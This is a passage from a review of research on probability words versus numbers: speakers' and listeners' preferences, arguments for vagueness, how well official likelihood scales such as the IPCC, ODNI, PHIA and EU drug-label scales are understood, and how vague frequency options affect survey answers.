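Budescu and Wallsten describe three studies of this preference. Erev and Cohen (1990) had basketball experts predict events in coming games for students, who then ranked gambles on those events. Some of the students later made their own predictions for others to use. Brun and Teigen (1988) questioned physicians and patients, and Wallsten, Budescu, Zwick and Kemp (1993) surveyed 442 students.

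| Study | Gave words, or preferred to | Preferred to receive numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Erev and Cohen | 3 of 4 experts, 14 of 21 students | 27 of 36 students |
| Brun and Teigen | 50 of 66 physicians | 38 of 64 patients |
| Wallsten and colleagues | 65% of students | 70% of the same students |

The physicians and patients were different people, so their answers might only show that doctors like words and patients like numbers. The survey asked each person about both roles. Only 35 percent wanted to give words and receive numbers, and almost nobody wanted the reverse. If everyone chose either words or numbers for each role, another 35 percent wanted numbers both ways and 30 percent wanted words both ways. So most people preferred to give words and most preferred to receive numbers, which researchers call the "preference paradox", but only about a third had both preferences.

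People who preferred words found them easier, more natural and more personal, while people who preferred numbers valued their precision. Those who usually used words would switch to numbers if they had solid evidence or the occasion was important enough.

In *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?*, Juanchich and Sirota (2019) point out that many earlier studies made people choose between a vague word and an exact percentage. Those who picked the word may have preferred it for its vagueness rather than for being a word. When Du and colleagues had people choose between a word such as "possible" and a range such as "30%–40%", most chose the range.

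Juanchich and Sirota let people say how likely something was in whatever form they liked. In interviews with 55 people, 83 percent of answers were in words when the question was about a fact the person didn't know, such as whether Reynes is a village in France. The share was 75 percent for questions about what someone else would do, such as agreeing to give blood, and 36 percent for questions about dice and cards. In a later experiment, 220 people saw a pie chart showing the exact probability of each event. In that experiment, 42 percent of their answers were in words, and the kind of event no longer made a clear difference. That share may be too high, because the charts showed either 25 or 50 percent and the researchers counted "half the time" as words.

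Listeners' preference for numbers isn't universal either. Juanchich and Sirota cite a study of patients in which 35 percent wanted words, 32 percent wanted numbers and 22 percent had no preference. Dhami and Mandel (2022) report in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* that physicians were less inclined to use words for a drug's more severe side effects. They conclude that both speakers and listeners prefer numbers when the matter is serious.

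### The argument from imprecise opinion

People thus use words mainly when they can't work out the probability. There is an argument that they are right to:

1. A person's opinion about the chance of a single event is usually imprecise.
2. A report should be no more precise than the opinion behind it.
3. Probability words are imprecise, and numbers are precise.
4. Therefore, words report such opinions better than numbers do.

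The first premise is true of most people and most events, though not of dice rolls. But some opinions are more precise than the available words. Dhami and Mandel note that converting forecasts to a coarser scale makes them less accurate, which would not happen if the finer differences between a forecaster's numbers were meaningless.

Kent's critics had the second premise in mind when they complained of false precision. It only rules out reports that are more precise than the opinion behind them. A forecaster who thinks the chance of rain is between 70 and 75 percent and says "likely" satisfies the premise but leaves out most of what they know. It is hard to see why a report should be much less precise than the opinion, either.

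The third premise is false as stated, because numerical estimates can be imprecise, as "about 70 percent" and "between 60 and 80 percent" are. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of rain at 68 to 72 percent and another puts it at 50 to 90 percent. Both may say "likely", but the word's vagueness doesn't show how unsure either forecaster is, so a listener can't tell their opinions apart. Hearing the ranges would tell the listener how high each forecaster puts the chance and how unsure each one is.

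Budescu and Wallsten accept that ranges have this advantage, but reply that words compensate because a phrase can also suggest that some probabilities within its range are more credible than others. "Between 60 and 80 percent" doesn't show whether the speaker favours 70 over 62. It also has sharp ends, while an imprecise opinion probably fades out gradually. These are defects, but a speaker can mostly fix the first by adding "most probably about 70", and an error at the ends of a range is small compared with the differences between people's readings of "likely". The argument therefore supports vague reports over exact ones when opinions are vague, but not words over ranges.

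Two people can use the same probability word and understand it differently without noticing, which Budescu and Wallsten call the "illusion of communication." Dhami and Mandel report that how well people think they have communicated is unrelated to how well they actually have. If one person says "60 to 80 percent" and the other was thinking of 40, they will at least discover that they disagree.

### When vagueness helps

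Economists have asked whether vagueness can be useful between people who want the same thing. In *Why is Language Vague?*, first written in 1999, Lipman (2025) gives an argument that it can't. A speaker observes something, such as a man's height, and sends one of a few words to a listener, who acts on it. The outcome is equally good or bad for both. The language is precise if the speaker always uses the same word for the same height, and vague if the word sometimes varies. A speaker whose word varies is in effect switching at random between several precise rules. The average result can't be better than that of the best rule, so the pair would do at least as well by always using that one.

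In Lipman's example, the listener has to pick out a stranger at an airport and can see only who is taller than whom. Suppose there are three people, all heights are equally common, and the speaker can say only "tall" or "short". The best plan is for the speaker to say "tall" for any height above the median and "short" for the rest, and for the listener to approach the tallest person on hearing "tall" and the shortest on hearing "short". This succeeds 58 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for a blind guess. If the speaker has no cut-off and instead becomes steadily more likely to say "tall" as the height increases, the success rate is 50 percent.

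Many of the obvious objections to the model fail. A speaker who can't judge the height exactly can still draw a sharp line between beliefs about the height. If "tall" means something different for children, it can have a separate sharp line for them. Sharp lines might be hard to remember, but this would justify vagueness only if vague meanings were easier to remember, and Lipman knew of no model in which they are.

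Lipman thinks vagueness is obviously useful and concludes that the model leaves something out. He suggests that vague terms may help when nobody can foresee every case, as when a contract requires "appropriate care". He also suggests that people "have a vague view of the world" to begin with, rather than precise views that they report vaguely. This is the first premise of the argument for words, and Lipman knows of no model that captures it.

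Égré, Spector and colleagues (2020), in *On the Optimality of Vagueness*, defend the vague word "around". They imagine a guest who is sure that between 40 and 100 people came to a party and thinks 70 is the most likely number. "Between 40 and 100" is safe but leaves out the guest's best guess. "Between 60 and 80" is more informative but could be false. "Around 70" gives the best guess without ruling out 55 or 85.

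Égré and Spector (2024), in *Explaining vague language*, work through a similar case with numbers. Attendance can be any multiple of ten from 0 to 80, and the listener starts with no idea which figure is right. The table shows what the speaker believes and what the listener believes after each message.

| Attendance | Speaker | Listener after "between 10 and 70" | Listener after "around 40" |
|---|---|---|---|
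| 40 | 64% | 14% | 20% |
| 30 or 50 | 16% each | 14% each | 16% each |
| 20 or 60 | 1% each | 14% each | 12% each |
| 10 or 70 | 1% each | 14% each | 8% each |
| 0 or 80 | 0% | 0% | 4% each |

The listener takes "around 40" to mean "within some distance of 40" and treats distances of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 as equally probable. An attendance of 40 fits all five distances, 30 fits four of them, and 0 fits only one, so the listener's belief peaks at 40, as the speaker's does. Égré and Spector measure the gap between the two beliefs with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when they match. The divergence is 0.65 for "around 40" and 0.89 for "between 10 and 70", the smallest gap of any "between" message.

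"Between 10 and 70" is the best of them only because the measure gives an infinite penalty to any message that rules out something the speaker thinks possible. "Between 30 and 50" gets that penalty even though it covers 96 percent of the speaker's belief. If the listener allowed a 4 percent chance that the true figure lay outside that range, spread evenly over the other six values, the gap would be only 0.24. Égré and colleagues could fairly reply that such a listener is treating "between" as slightly vague.

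The comparison also leaves out messages that state probabilities, such as "there is a 64 percent chance that it was 40". Égré and Spector admit that vague words would have no advantage if speakers could spell out their beliefs without extra effort, and Lipman makes the same point in reply. The two results are compatible, because a vague word can be the best short message even if a full statement of the speaker's beliefs is at least as good when length doesn't matter. For a single yes-or-no event, the full statement is often short, since "60 to 80 percent, probably 70" takes hardly longer to say than "there's a pretty good chance".

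Vagueness can also help a group whose members would otherwise all make the same mistake. Erev, Wallsten and Neal (1991) put people in groups of seven. In each round, one member saw a spinner with three sectors and described the chances to the others in words or numbers. Three members then bet privately on a sector, and the other three only watched. Some groups earned the most when all the bettors chose the same sector, and others when the bettors chose different ones. Describers used words increasingly often over the rounds in the groups that gained from different bets, but not in those that gained from agreement. Juanchich and Sirota note that describers still chose numbers more often overall, as one would expect when the chances are plain to see.

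Disagreement can help when a group needs only one winner. Suppose the largest sector covers half the spinner. If exact figures lead all three bettors to choose that sector, the group succeeds half the time. If vague words lead them to bet at random, at least one of them wins about 70 percent of the time. But the group would succeed every time if someone assigned each bettor a different sector. People in the experiment used vagueness to spread their bets, which is consistent with Lipman's argument because a precise plan would have worked better if they had been able to make one.

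### Forecasts that nobody can prove wrong

Some reasons for speaking vaguely benefit only the speaker. If a forecaster gives many events a 90 percent chance and only half of them happen, anyone can see the error. A forecaster who called them all "quite possible" can claim to have been right however many happen. Beyth-Marom suspected that this is one reason experts insist on using words.

There is little direct evidence that speakers choose words to avoid blame. Erev and Cohen's basketball experts did not use words more often when the people relying on them had money at stake and so more reason to blame them. But there were only four experts, and three of them used words for nearly everything, so there was little room for an increase. Dhami and Mandel think that speakers may exploit probability words in this way, since a word can help them keep their credibility after a wrong prediction. This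 explains why speakers might have the motive but doesn't show that they do.

Speakers don't seem to gain more trust initially by using words instead of numbers. Dhami and Mandel report that people found speakers equally credible whether they used words, exact numbers or ranges. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues ran five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people. They found that admitting uncertainty about a fact reduced trust only slightly, and mostly when the admission was in words. Speakers who avoid numbers for fear of looking unsure may therefore be making a mistake.

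### Are people more accurate in words?

In 1983 the psychologist Alf Zimmer argued that people should reason better in words than in numbers. Probability theory dates only from the seventeenth century, while people have talked about uncertainty for far longer. He thought people make predictions by weighing arguments, and that producing numbers takes extra effort and makes them more prone to bias. In his experiments, German speakers who answered in words showed less of two common errors, overconfidence and changing their minds too little in response to new evidence. But they had only about five phrases to choose from, and Zimmer had no matching group that answered in numbers.

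Controlled tests found little difference between words and numbers. Rapoport, Wallsten, Erev and Cohen (1990) showed people balls drawn from one of two urns and asked them to update their opinion after each draw, using words in one session and numbers in another. Answers in words varied more, so their typical error was larger. But when the researchers translated each phrase as the probability it fitted best, the average answer was closer to the correct one for words than for numbers. When they used the centre of the phrase's membership function instead, people updated too little, and to the same degree in both sessions. Which format was more accurate depended partly on how the researchers turned words into numbers.

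In another study, 21 people judged whether 600 statements about geography, history and population were true. Their answers in words and in numbers agreed closely, but people were somewhat more overconfident when they used words. They also answered "0.5" more often than "toss-up". Budescu and Wallsten suggest that people answer 0.5 when their opinion is vague, because nobody can fault that answer whether the statement is true or false. If so, people can protect themselves with numbers as well as with words, and numerical answers may make them look less overconfident than they are.

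Decisions based on words also turn out about as well, on average, as decisions based on numbers. In one experiment, people bid on gambles after describing the chances in their own words or in numbers. With numbers, they won 1.2 percent more and lost 4.7 percent less. When one person described the chances and another bid, average bids and expected winnings were the same in both formats. Erev and Cohen's students did equally well with the experts' words and numbers.

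These results are surprising because people read the same word so differently. Budescu and Wallsten's explanation is that people's readings are scattered around a reasonable value, so the errors largely cancel out over many decisions. That is little help to a patient who makes a decision once. However, in one experiment, people estimating how often an event would happen in 100 tries did as well with words as with numbers when there were two possible outcomes, but worse with words when there were four.

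Words and numbers can also lead to opposite errors that average out. González-Vallejo, Erev and Wallsten (1994) had people rank gambles in which the larger prizes were less probable. People who saw the chances in numbers tended to favour the most probable prizes, while those who saw them in words tended to favour the largest. The people given words therefore earned more when the large prizes were the better bets, and the people given numbers earned more when the probable ones were. Total earnings were about equal because the experiment included the same number of each case. Choices between treatments or investments may not be balanced in this way.

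These tasks also rarely required people to combine several probabilities. Mandel, Dhami and colleagues (2021), in *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers*, point out that experts often have to combine several estimates and that nobody learns to do arithmetic with words. If two independent events each have a 70 percent chance of happening, the chance that both happen is 49 percent, but there is no comparable rule for two events that are each "likely".

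Recent work has revived part of Zimmer's claim. In *The Metacognitive Sensitivity of Verbal Expressions of Confidence in a Perceptual Decision*, a 2026 preprint, people made judgments about what they saw and reported their confidence in words or in numbers. The words distinguished correct judgments from mistaken ones more reliably than the numbers did. In *A Comparison Between Numeric Confidence Ratings and Verbal Confidence Statements*, Seale-Carlisle, Grabman and colleagues (2025) found that fine numerical scales predicted the accuracy of eyewitness identifications better than coarse ones, but that the witnesses' own words contained information about accuracy that the numbers did not. They recommend asking witnesses for both.

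## Official scales that give words fixed numbers

An organisation that prefers words to numbers can define its words by publishing an *official scale*, a list that assigns a range of probabilities or frequencies to each approved word. Kent's table was an early attempt at one.

### Four scales compared

The climate panel's scale dates from 2010, and the table below follows the version that Teigen reproduces. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both*, examined three of the panel's later special reports and noted that the panel had not updated its rules for uncertain language since 2010, despite complaints that authors applied them inconsistently. The panel's next assessment is still a draft. Outside experts had reviewed the first version by the time the authors met in November 2026 (Davies 2026, *IPCC Lead Author Meeting 3*).

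The American scale comes from *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies. Later amendments concern training and the official who hears analysts' complaints, not the scale. The British scale comes from *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), which sets standards for British analysts. The European Commission's labels tell patients how often a medicine causes a side effect. The table includes the three that *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) defines.

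| Climate panel | United States | United Kingdom | European drug labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain: 99–100% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95% to just under 100% | – |
| Very likely: 90–100% | Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% | – |
| Likely: 66–100% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: 55–75% | – |
| About as likely as not: 33–66% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40% to just under 50% | – |
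| Unlikely: 0–33% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% | – |
| Very unlikely: 0–10% | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% | Common: 1–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to 5% | Rare: 0.01–0.1%; very rare: below 0.01% |

Some of the climate panel's ranges lie inside others. "Likely" runs up to 100 percent, so a 95 percent chance is both "very likely" and "likely". Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, point out that this isn't intuitive. Many readers will assume that an author would have written "very likely" if it applied, and will take "likely" to mean 66 to 90 percent. The European Food Safety Authority, whose scale shares many of the panel's words, defines "likely" that way.

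Adjacent ranges on the American scale overlap only at their end points, so a 20 percent chance counts as both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". The scale leaves out chances below 1 percent and above 99. The British scale has gaps between its ranges, such as the one between 20 and 25 percent. Most of them disappear if analysts round to the nearest 5 percent, but "realistic possibility" stops just short of 50 percent and "likely" starts at about 55, so the scale has no phrase for an exactly even chance.

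Organisations can use different words for the same chance. A 40 percent chance is "unlikely" in an American assessment, a "realistic possibility" in a British one and "about as likely as not" in a climate report. Drug labels differ most from the rest. A side effect in 5 percent of patients is "common", while the climate panel calls a 5 percent chance "very unlikely". This makes some sense, since 5 percent is a lot for a side effect, but patients can't be expected to know how common side effects usually are.

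Writers also have to keep the scale separate from other wording. ODNI approves a second set of terms for the same seven ranges, including "remote" and "improbable", but strongly encourages analysts not to mix the two sets. To avoid confusion, it also forbids them to put a likelihood and a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence. The book chapter *Uncertainty* (2022) explains that the climate panel also has a confidence scale. Janzwood reports criticism that the differences between the panel's scales are unclear, and Teigen notes that the panel's reports repeatedly use "can" and "could", which have no official range. A separate PHIA standard says that British analysts who use other wording for a probability should explain what it means.

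### Whether readers take the intended meaning

David Budescu and colleagues tested the climate panel's scale on sentences from its own reports, such as a forecast that heat waves would "very likely" become more frequent. Readers gave their best estimate of the probability the authors had in mind. The follow-up had more than 11,000 participants in 24 countries. Wintle and colleagues later ran a similar experiment on the American scale, and another team tested NATO's scale. The table shows how often readers' best estimates fell inside the official range.

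| Scale and test | Word alone, no guide | Word, with a guide to look up | Word with its range in the sentence | Range alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate panel, earlier experiment | 21% | 19% | 30% | – |
| Climate panel, 24 countries | – | 27% | 40% | – |
| United States, 924 people | 59% | 64% | 82% | – |
| NATO, 902 people | – | 40% | 69% | 69% |

In the earlier climate experiment, readers did no better than chance unless the numbers were in the sentence. Random numbers from 0 to 100 would fall within the panel's ranges for "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely" about 22 percent of the time on average. The readers' average estimates were 54 percent for "likely" and 44 percent for "unlikely". In the follow-up, people clicked the link to the guide only one time in eight.

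Budescu's team attributed the low agreement partly to readers' existing beliefs. Interpretations varied with ideology and views on climate change. Someone who doubts that the climate is warming may give a low number for "very likely" because they are reporting their own opinion. Beyth-Marom suspected that her forecasters had also reported their own opinions.

Readers agreed much more with the American scale, even though random answers would fall within its ranges about as rarely, 20 percent of the time. Wintle and colleagues think one reason is that its ranges don't contain one another. The subject probably mattered too, because readers' political orientation had no detectable effect on their estimates of the intelligence statements. The readers may also have been unusually attentive, since they had signed up to hear about a research project.

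Wintle and colleagues mainly measured how much each reader's range for a phrase overlapped with the official one. Readers gave the lowest and highest probability the writer could have meant, and the researchers divided the number of points in both ranges by the number in either. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15 percent and the official range is 5 to 20, the ranges share 10 points and together cover 19, so the overlap is 53 percent. The average overlap was 32 percent with no guide and 66 percent with the numbers in brackets after the phrase. A link to the guide raised it only to 39 percent, and a box that appeared when readers moved the mouse over the phrase raised it to 40.

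Under this strict measure, a reader who takes "likely" to mean 60 to 70 percent scores 40, even though that range lies within the official 55 to 80. A later reanalysis with a more lenient measure raised the scores, but they were still higher with brackets.

The guides did little partly because people didn't use them. Fewer than half of those with a link opened it, and those who did looked at it for about two of the eight statements. But in the NATO experiment, everyone saw the scale shortly before reading a forecast, and those whose forecast gave only the word still did badly. The forecast said it was "likely" or "unlikely" that half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive or, in other versions, that half would die. The median estimate was close to 50 percent for both words.

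The researchers suspect that some people can't connect a probability word with a number at all. In the group that saw only words, about 11 percent gave roughly 50 as their lowest, best and highest estimate. The forecast's wording may partly explain this, because it was about "half of these civilians" and readers who saw no other number could easily have repeated that one. Only 6 percent of people who saw just the range gave a best estimate of about 50, compared with 37 percent of those who saw just a word, but the range group had other numbers to repeat.

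Readers who saw only the range agreed with the scale as often as those who also saw the word, so the word wasn't needed to convey the probability, though it may have conveyed other things. Some people in the same experiment saw the scale's words listed in order without their ranges. Their best estimates were about as accurate as those of people who saw the full scale and then read only the word.

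### When "rare" means one in ten

The European drug labels are much further from ordinary usage. Andreadis and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of how the public understands probability words about health. In the studies they could pool, people took "rare" to mean 10 percent on average, which is 100 times the official maximum. They took "common" to mean 59 percent on average, while the official maximum is 10 percent. In two large studies of the European labels, with 1,053 people in total, an average of 70 percent misinterpreted them, and errors were more frequent for rarer events.

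The average for "rare" is higher than a typical reader's estimate, because individual answers ran from 0 to 80 percent and a few high ones can raise an average a lot. If 99 people in 100 answered 0 and one answered 10 percent, the average would already be at the top of the official range. But the 70 percent error rate doesn't have this problem, and it shows that the labels mislead most patients. The labels lead patients to overestimate a medicine's risks.

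Adding numbers to these labels may not be enough. In one of the trials that Andreadis and colleagues include, Knapp, Gardner and Woolf told 339 users of a cancer information website the risks of a treatment's side effects. Some saw only numbers, such as "up to 1 in 10", and others also saw an official word, such as "common". Both groups overestimated the risks, but the group that saw the word overestimated them far more. In the NATO experiment the added word did no harm, probably because "likely" and "60 to 90 percent" are close in ordinary usage. "Common" and "up to 1 in 10" are further apart, so a patient who sees both may rely more on the word than on the number.

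### Scales built from readers' own judgments

If readers won't adopt an official scale, an organisation could instead base the scale on what readers already take the words to mean. Ho and colleagues tried this with the climate survey. About 340 Americans gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability meant by each of four phrases, shown without a surrounding sentence. The researchers turned these answers into ranges in two ways. The simpler method uses only the best estimates and puts the boundary between two neighbouring phrases at the number that equally many people gave for each.

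The other method uses membership functions. Each person's curve for a phrase rises in a straight line from 0 at their lowest probability to 1 at their best estimate, then falls back to 0 at their highest. The researchers averaged these curves across people and assigned each probability to the phrase with the highest average at that point.

| Phrase | Climate panel | From best estimates | From membership functions |
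|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 65–100% | 75–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 45–65% | 40–75% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 15–45% | 15–40% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 0–15% | 0–15% |

Ho and colleagues then checked the scales against the estimates that British and Australian readers had given for the panel's sentences. The new ranges contained 40 percent of the estimates with the first method and 43 percent with the second. The panel's ranges contained 27 percent in Britain and 25 percent in Australia, even though readers could look them up. The Australian gain may be smaller than it seems, because the printed confidence interval for the 25 percent figure runs from 29 to 38, so either the figure or the interval must be wrong.

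A scale of this kind fits readers better, but 43 percent is still low, and that result also depends on who the readers were. The first method's range for "likely" ends at 65 percent, but people in Kucharski's quiz put the word at 73 percent on average. Under both methods, an author can also call something "likely" when it will probably not happen, because the range begins below 50 percent. It begins there partly because the list had no phrase for an even chance, so "likely" and "unlikely" had to divide the middle.

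The results were better with intelligence analysts. Thirty-four Canadian analysts rated how well each multiple of ten from 0 to 100 fitted each of eight phrases, and 27 British analysts did a similar task to test the resulting scale. Of the British readings, 79 percent fell within the ranges of the scale built from the Canadian ratings, compared with 53 percent for the American scale and 56 percent for an older British one.

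Most of the new scale's advantage over the American scale came from the two end phrases. The American ranges for "remote chance" (1 to 5 percent) and "almost certain" (95 to 99 percent) contain no multiple of ten, which probably explains why they matched 0 and 12 percent of the British analysts' readings, respectively. In a shorter version without these phrases, the American scale scored 81 percent and the new one 79 percent. This suggests that the American ranges are close to what analysts mean, except at the ends.

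Any scale has trouble with probabilities near 0 and 100 percent. The Canadian analysts put "remote chance" at 28 percent on average and "very unlikely" at 26, so they did not treat "remote chance" as the less likely of the two. Wintle and colleagues, who built a similar scale from the answers of 809 people, also found that readers' estimates were less extreme than the official ranges at both ends. Errors contribute to this, since someone who misjudges a phrase meant to convey 1 percent can guess much higher but hardly any lower. Wintle and colleagues suggest reserving some words for the most extreme probabilities, but readers would then have to learn the special meanings.

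### Translating one person's words into another's

A different approach lets everyone keep their own words. A phrase's meaning depends partly on the speaker's other phrases, so its rank among them may be a better guide to what the speaker means than the phrase itself. Researchers tested this with 29 students at the University of Maryland. Each student chose seven phrases and ranked them from lowest to highest probability. The students chose 102 different phrases in total, and 64 of these appeared in only one list. Of the other 38, 25 had different ranks in different lists. One student ranked "almost certain" third from the bottom, and another ranked it sixth from the bottom.

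The students then used their own phrases to describe 100 spinners and 100 possible events, such as scientists finding a cure for AIDS within five years. Later they gave a numerical probability for each event. This showed which probabilities each student used each phrase for. To compare two students' phrases, the researchers measured the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of these probabilities. The gap is 0 if both students used their phrases for the same probabilities, and 1 if their probabilities did not overlap.

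For spinners, the average gap was 0.30 to 0.49 when the phrases had the same rank and 0.73 to 0.88 when they were one rank apart. For the real events, it was 0.34 to 0.50 and 0.54 to 0.72, respectively. Two people's fifth-ranked phrases therefore meant roughly the same thing, even if the phrases were different. Rank was also a slightly better predictor of how similar two phrases were than a comparison of the students' membership functions.

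The design made this result more likely. Students chose their phrases from menus arranged along a scale marked 0, 50 and 100 percent, and the researchers encouraged them to fill those three points first. Anyone who then spreads seven ordered phrases over the same 100 spinners will tend to use the fourth for the middle ones. The agreement was weaker for real events, which are closer to what people talk about. Real vocabularies also differ in size, although Karelitz and Budescu had some success translating between lists of different lengths.

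Ranking captures only how high a phrase's probability is. If "unlikely" is second in a doctor's list and "a small possibility" is second in the patient's, the translation will replace a phrase that emphasizes the chance of not having the illness with one that emphasizes the chance of having it. Both people must also rank their phrases in advance, which is feasible for two analysts who exchange messages every day but not for a leaflet with millions of readers.

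### What a fixed scale needs

An official scale can fix the meaning of words used without numbers only if readers can set aside what those words usually mean to them and the assigned meanings hold across contexts.

The evidence suggests that ordinary readers don't understand probability words as official scales define them. They misread "rare" by a factor of a hundred, and readers who had just seen a NATO scale still took "likely" and "unlikely" to mean nearly the same thing. Putting numbers in brackets helps, but readers can copy the number without changing their idea of the word, so this doesn't show that they have adopted the scale's definitions. Training people on a scale and later testing them on sentences with only the words would be more informative.

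Professionals might pass such a test within their own field. American weather forecasters have plenty of practice with the official meaning of "chance", but they gave the word a much lower number in a statement about the dangers of a flu shot, so they failed the second condition.

The second condition fails in general, because people read the same word differently depending on the base rate and the number of possible outcomes. Teigen notes that official scales seem to assume only two outcomes, so the "even chance" each player has in a raffle is far below the official range for that phrase. The condition comes closer to holding within a narrow field. In the health studies, "rare" averaged 14 percent for mild events and 10 percent for severe ones, and this difference is small compared with how far both averages are from the official range. The climate panel, however, applies one scale to everything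 from heat waves to sea levels.

A scale may still help report writers. PHIA argues that it forces analysts to make a clear judgment instead of writing that something "might happen". It also lets others check afterwards how often events that analysts called "likely" happened. For readers, the best-supported remedy is to put the numbers in the sentence. A range such as "55 to 75 percent" largely avoids PHIA's reason for using words, which is that numbers could make judgments seem too precise. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that wrote forecasts such as "very unlikely (1/10)" from 2004 to 2011. Its staff resisted at first because they feared readers would think someone had calculated the figures, but they got used to it.

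## Words such as "often" and "agree" as survey answers

Official scales define their words, but most questionnaires offer answers such as "often" or "somewhat agree" without defining them. Researchers score these answers as numbers, for instance 0 for "never" and 3 for "very often". What the score measures depends on how respondents arrive at their answers.

### From the question to the answer

When a survey question is "How often do you eat out?" and the options are "never", "sometimes", "often" and "very often", respondents have to decide what counts as eating out, recall or estimate how often they do it, compare that frequency with some standard, and pick the word that fits. If they are asked whether they agree with a statement such as "Restaurants are too expensive", they form an opinion instead of recalling meals, but the other steps are much the same.

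People differ in how they understand even the question itself. *Assessing frequency reports of mundane behaviors* (Schwarz, 1988) describes a British survey that asked people whether they had "looked at" various papers in the past three months. Some counted seeing a paper on a bookstall, while others thought the phrase meant reading it fairly fully.

Few people count when asked how often they did something. Ordinary, frequent events blend together in memory, so people remember a few and estimate the rest. In one study of restaurant meals, 62 percent of the people asked about the previous month tried to remember particular visits, compared with 32 percent of those asked about the previous three months. The first group reported 13.7 visits in one month, and the second reported 20.5 in three months, or about 7 a month. Both figures can hardly be right, so the number a person reports isn't always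 a reliable check on what they mean by "often".

The standard respondents compare themselves with affects their answers more when they answer in words than when they give counts. Someone who eats out six times a month may say "often" if they compare themselves with their parents and "sometimes" if they think of their colleagues. Questionnaires seldom name a standard, so respondents have to guess one. In *Conversational norms and the interpretation of vague quantifiers*, Wänke (2002) relates how people interpret words such as "often" and "rarely" to the norms of ordinary conversation.

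### How many times is "often"?

Simpson in 1944 and Hakel in 1968 asked people to put numbers on frequency words, and both found that the numbers varied widely. Wright, Gaskell and O'Muircheartaigh (1994), in *How much is 'quite a bit'?*, warn that such differences confound survey answers. Two people may choose different options because they behave differently or because they read the options differently.

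*Numeric Estimation and Response Options* (Al Baghal, 2014) reports an experiment in which 124 American students all judged the same kind of event. They saw a long list of word pairs, such as "city" with "Miami", in which each of 15 target words appeared 2, 4, 8, 12 or 16 times. They then reported how often each target word had appeared. About half answered with a number. The others chose from six options and afterwards gave the number of times they had meant by each.

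| Option | Average number of times | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.05 | 0 | 3 |
| Not often | 2.7 | 1 | 5 |
| Somewhat often | 5.6 | 3 | 13 |
| Fairly often | 8.7 | 4 | 15 |
| Quite often | 12.1 | 5 | 25 |
| Very often | 15.5 | 7 | 37 |

Every student put the six options in the same order, but one took "very often" to mean 7 times while another took "somewhat often" to mean 13. One student took "very often" to mean 37 times, though that student had seen no word more than 16 times.

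As with probability words, the meaning of these words depends on how common the event is. Pepper and Prytulak found in 1974 that "frequently" stands for a lower number when the event is rare. For example, according to Smith's *Improving Cross-National Survey Research by Measuring the Intensity of Response Categories* (1997), people who "usually" vote do so about once a year, while people who "usually" dine out do so more than once a week.

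Respondents adjust the meaning of a word such as "often" to the question, which does little harm if a researcher only compares answers to the same question and all respondents adjust the word in the same way. But Schaeffer showed in 1991 that comparisons between groups can change when researchers convert the words to counts. Suppose older people are bored twice a week and call that "often", while younger people are bored four times a week and call that "sometimes". A researcher who compared only the words would wrongly conclude that older people are bored more often. Bradburn and Miles suggested in 1979 that researchers ask respondents for the number they mean by each word.

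Such differences are a practical problem in health and education surveys. Schneider and Stone (2016), in *The meaning of vaguely quantified frequency response options*, found that what people meant by the options on a quality-of-life questionnaire depended on their medical status and age. Universities often use surveys to compare groups of students, and *Examining the Meaning of Vague Quantifiers in Higher Education* points out that these comparisons assume the options mean the same thing to each group.

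### What people learn from the options

Schwarz and Hippler (1990), in *Response Alternatives*, argue that respondents treat response options as part of a conversation. Respondents assume that the researcher had a reason for choosing these options, and use them to work out what the question means and what a normal answer would be. Researchers, by contrast, usually treat the options as a measuring device that people use once they have an answer.

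The main evidence comes from *Response scales*, a 1985 study by Schwarz, Hippler, Deutsch and Strack. They asked 132 German adults how long they watched television each day. One version of the question had six options from "up to half an hour" to "more than 2½ hours", and the other had six from "up to 2½ hours" to "more than 4½ hours". Of those shown the lower options, 16.2 percent (11 of 68) reported watching for more than 2½ hours, compared with 37.5 percent (24 of 64) of those shown the higher ones. With so few people, the size of the effect is uncertain, but *Frequency reports across age groups* notes that researchers have observed it in a wide range of cases.

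Schwarz and Hippler's explanation is that people take the middle of the list to be the average and estimate their own viewing from there. Another possibility is that people remember their viewing but don't want to tick an option that makes them look unusual. If so, the effect should be stronger when people report on themselves than on others. Schwarz describes a test in which American students reported weekly viewing on a scale with either low or high options. The high options raised the share reporting more than 10 hours by 32 percentage points when students described themselves, 37 points for a close friend and 58 points for a typical undergraduate. The less students knew about the person's viewing, the more they relied on the options, which fits estimation better than embarrassment. The effect also disappeared when people could first refresh their memory with a television guide.

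The answer options can also affect later answers. People who reported their television viewing on the low scale gave answers near the top of it, and then said television played a bigger part in their leisure time than people who had used the high scale did. Even experienced physicians were more likely to think a symptom occurring "twice a week" was serious if the patient had reported it on a low-frequency scale.

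Answer options can also change how people interpret the question. Schwarz and colleagues asked people how often they were "really irritated". Some got a scale from "several times daily" to "less than once a week", and others got one from "several times a year" to "less than once every three months". People who used the first scale later gave milder examples of irritating experiences. They apparently reasoned that nobody is seriously irritated several times a day, so the question must be about small annoyances.

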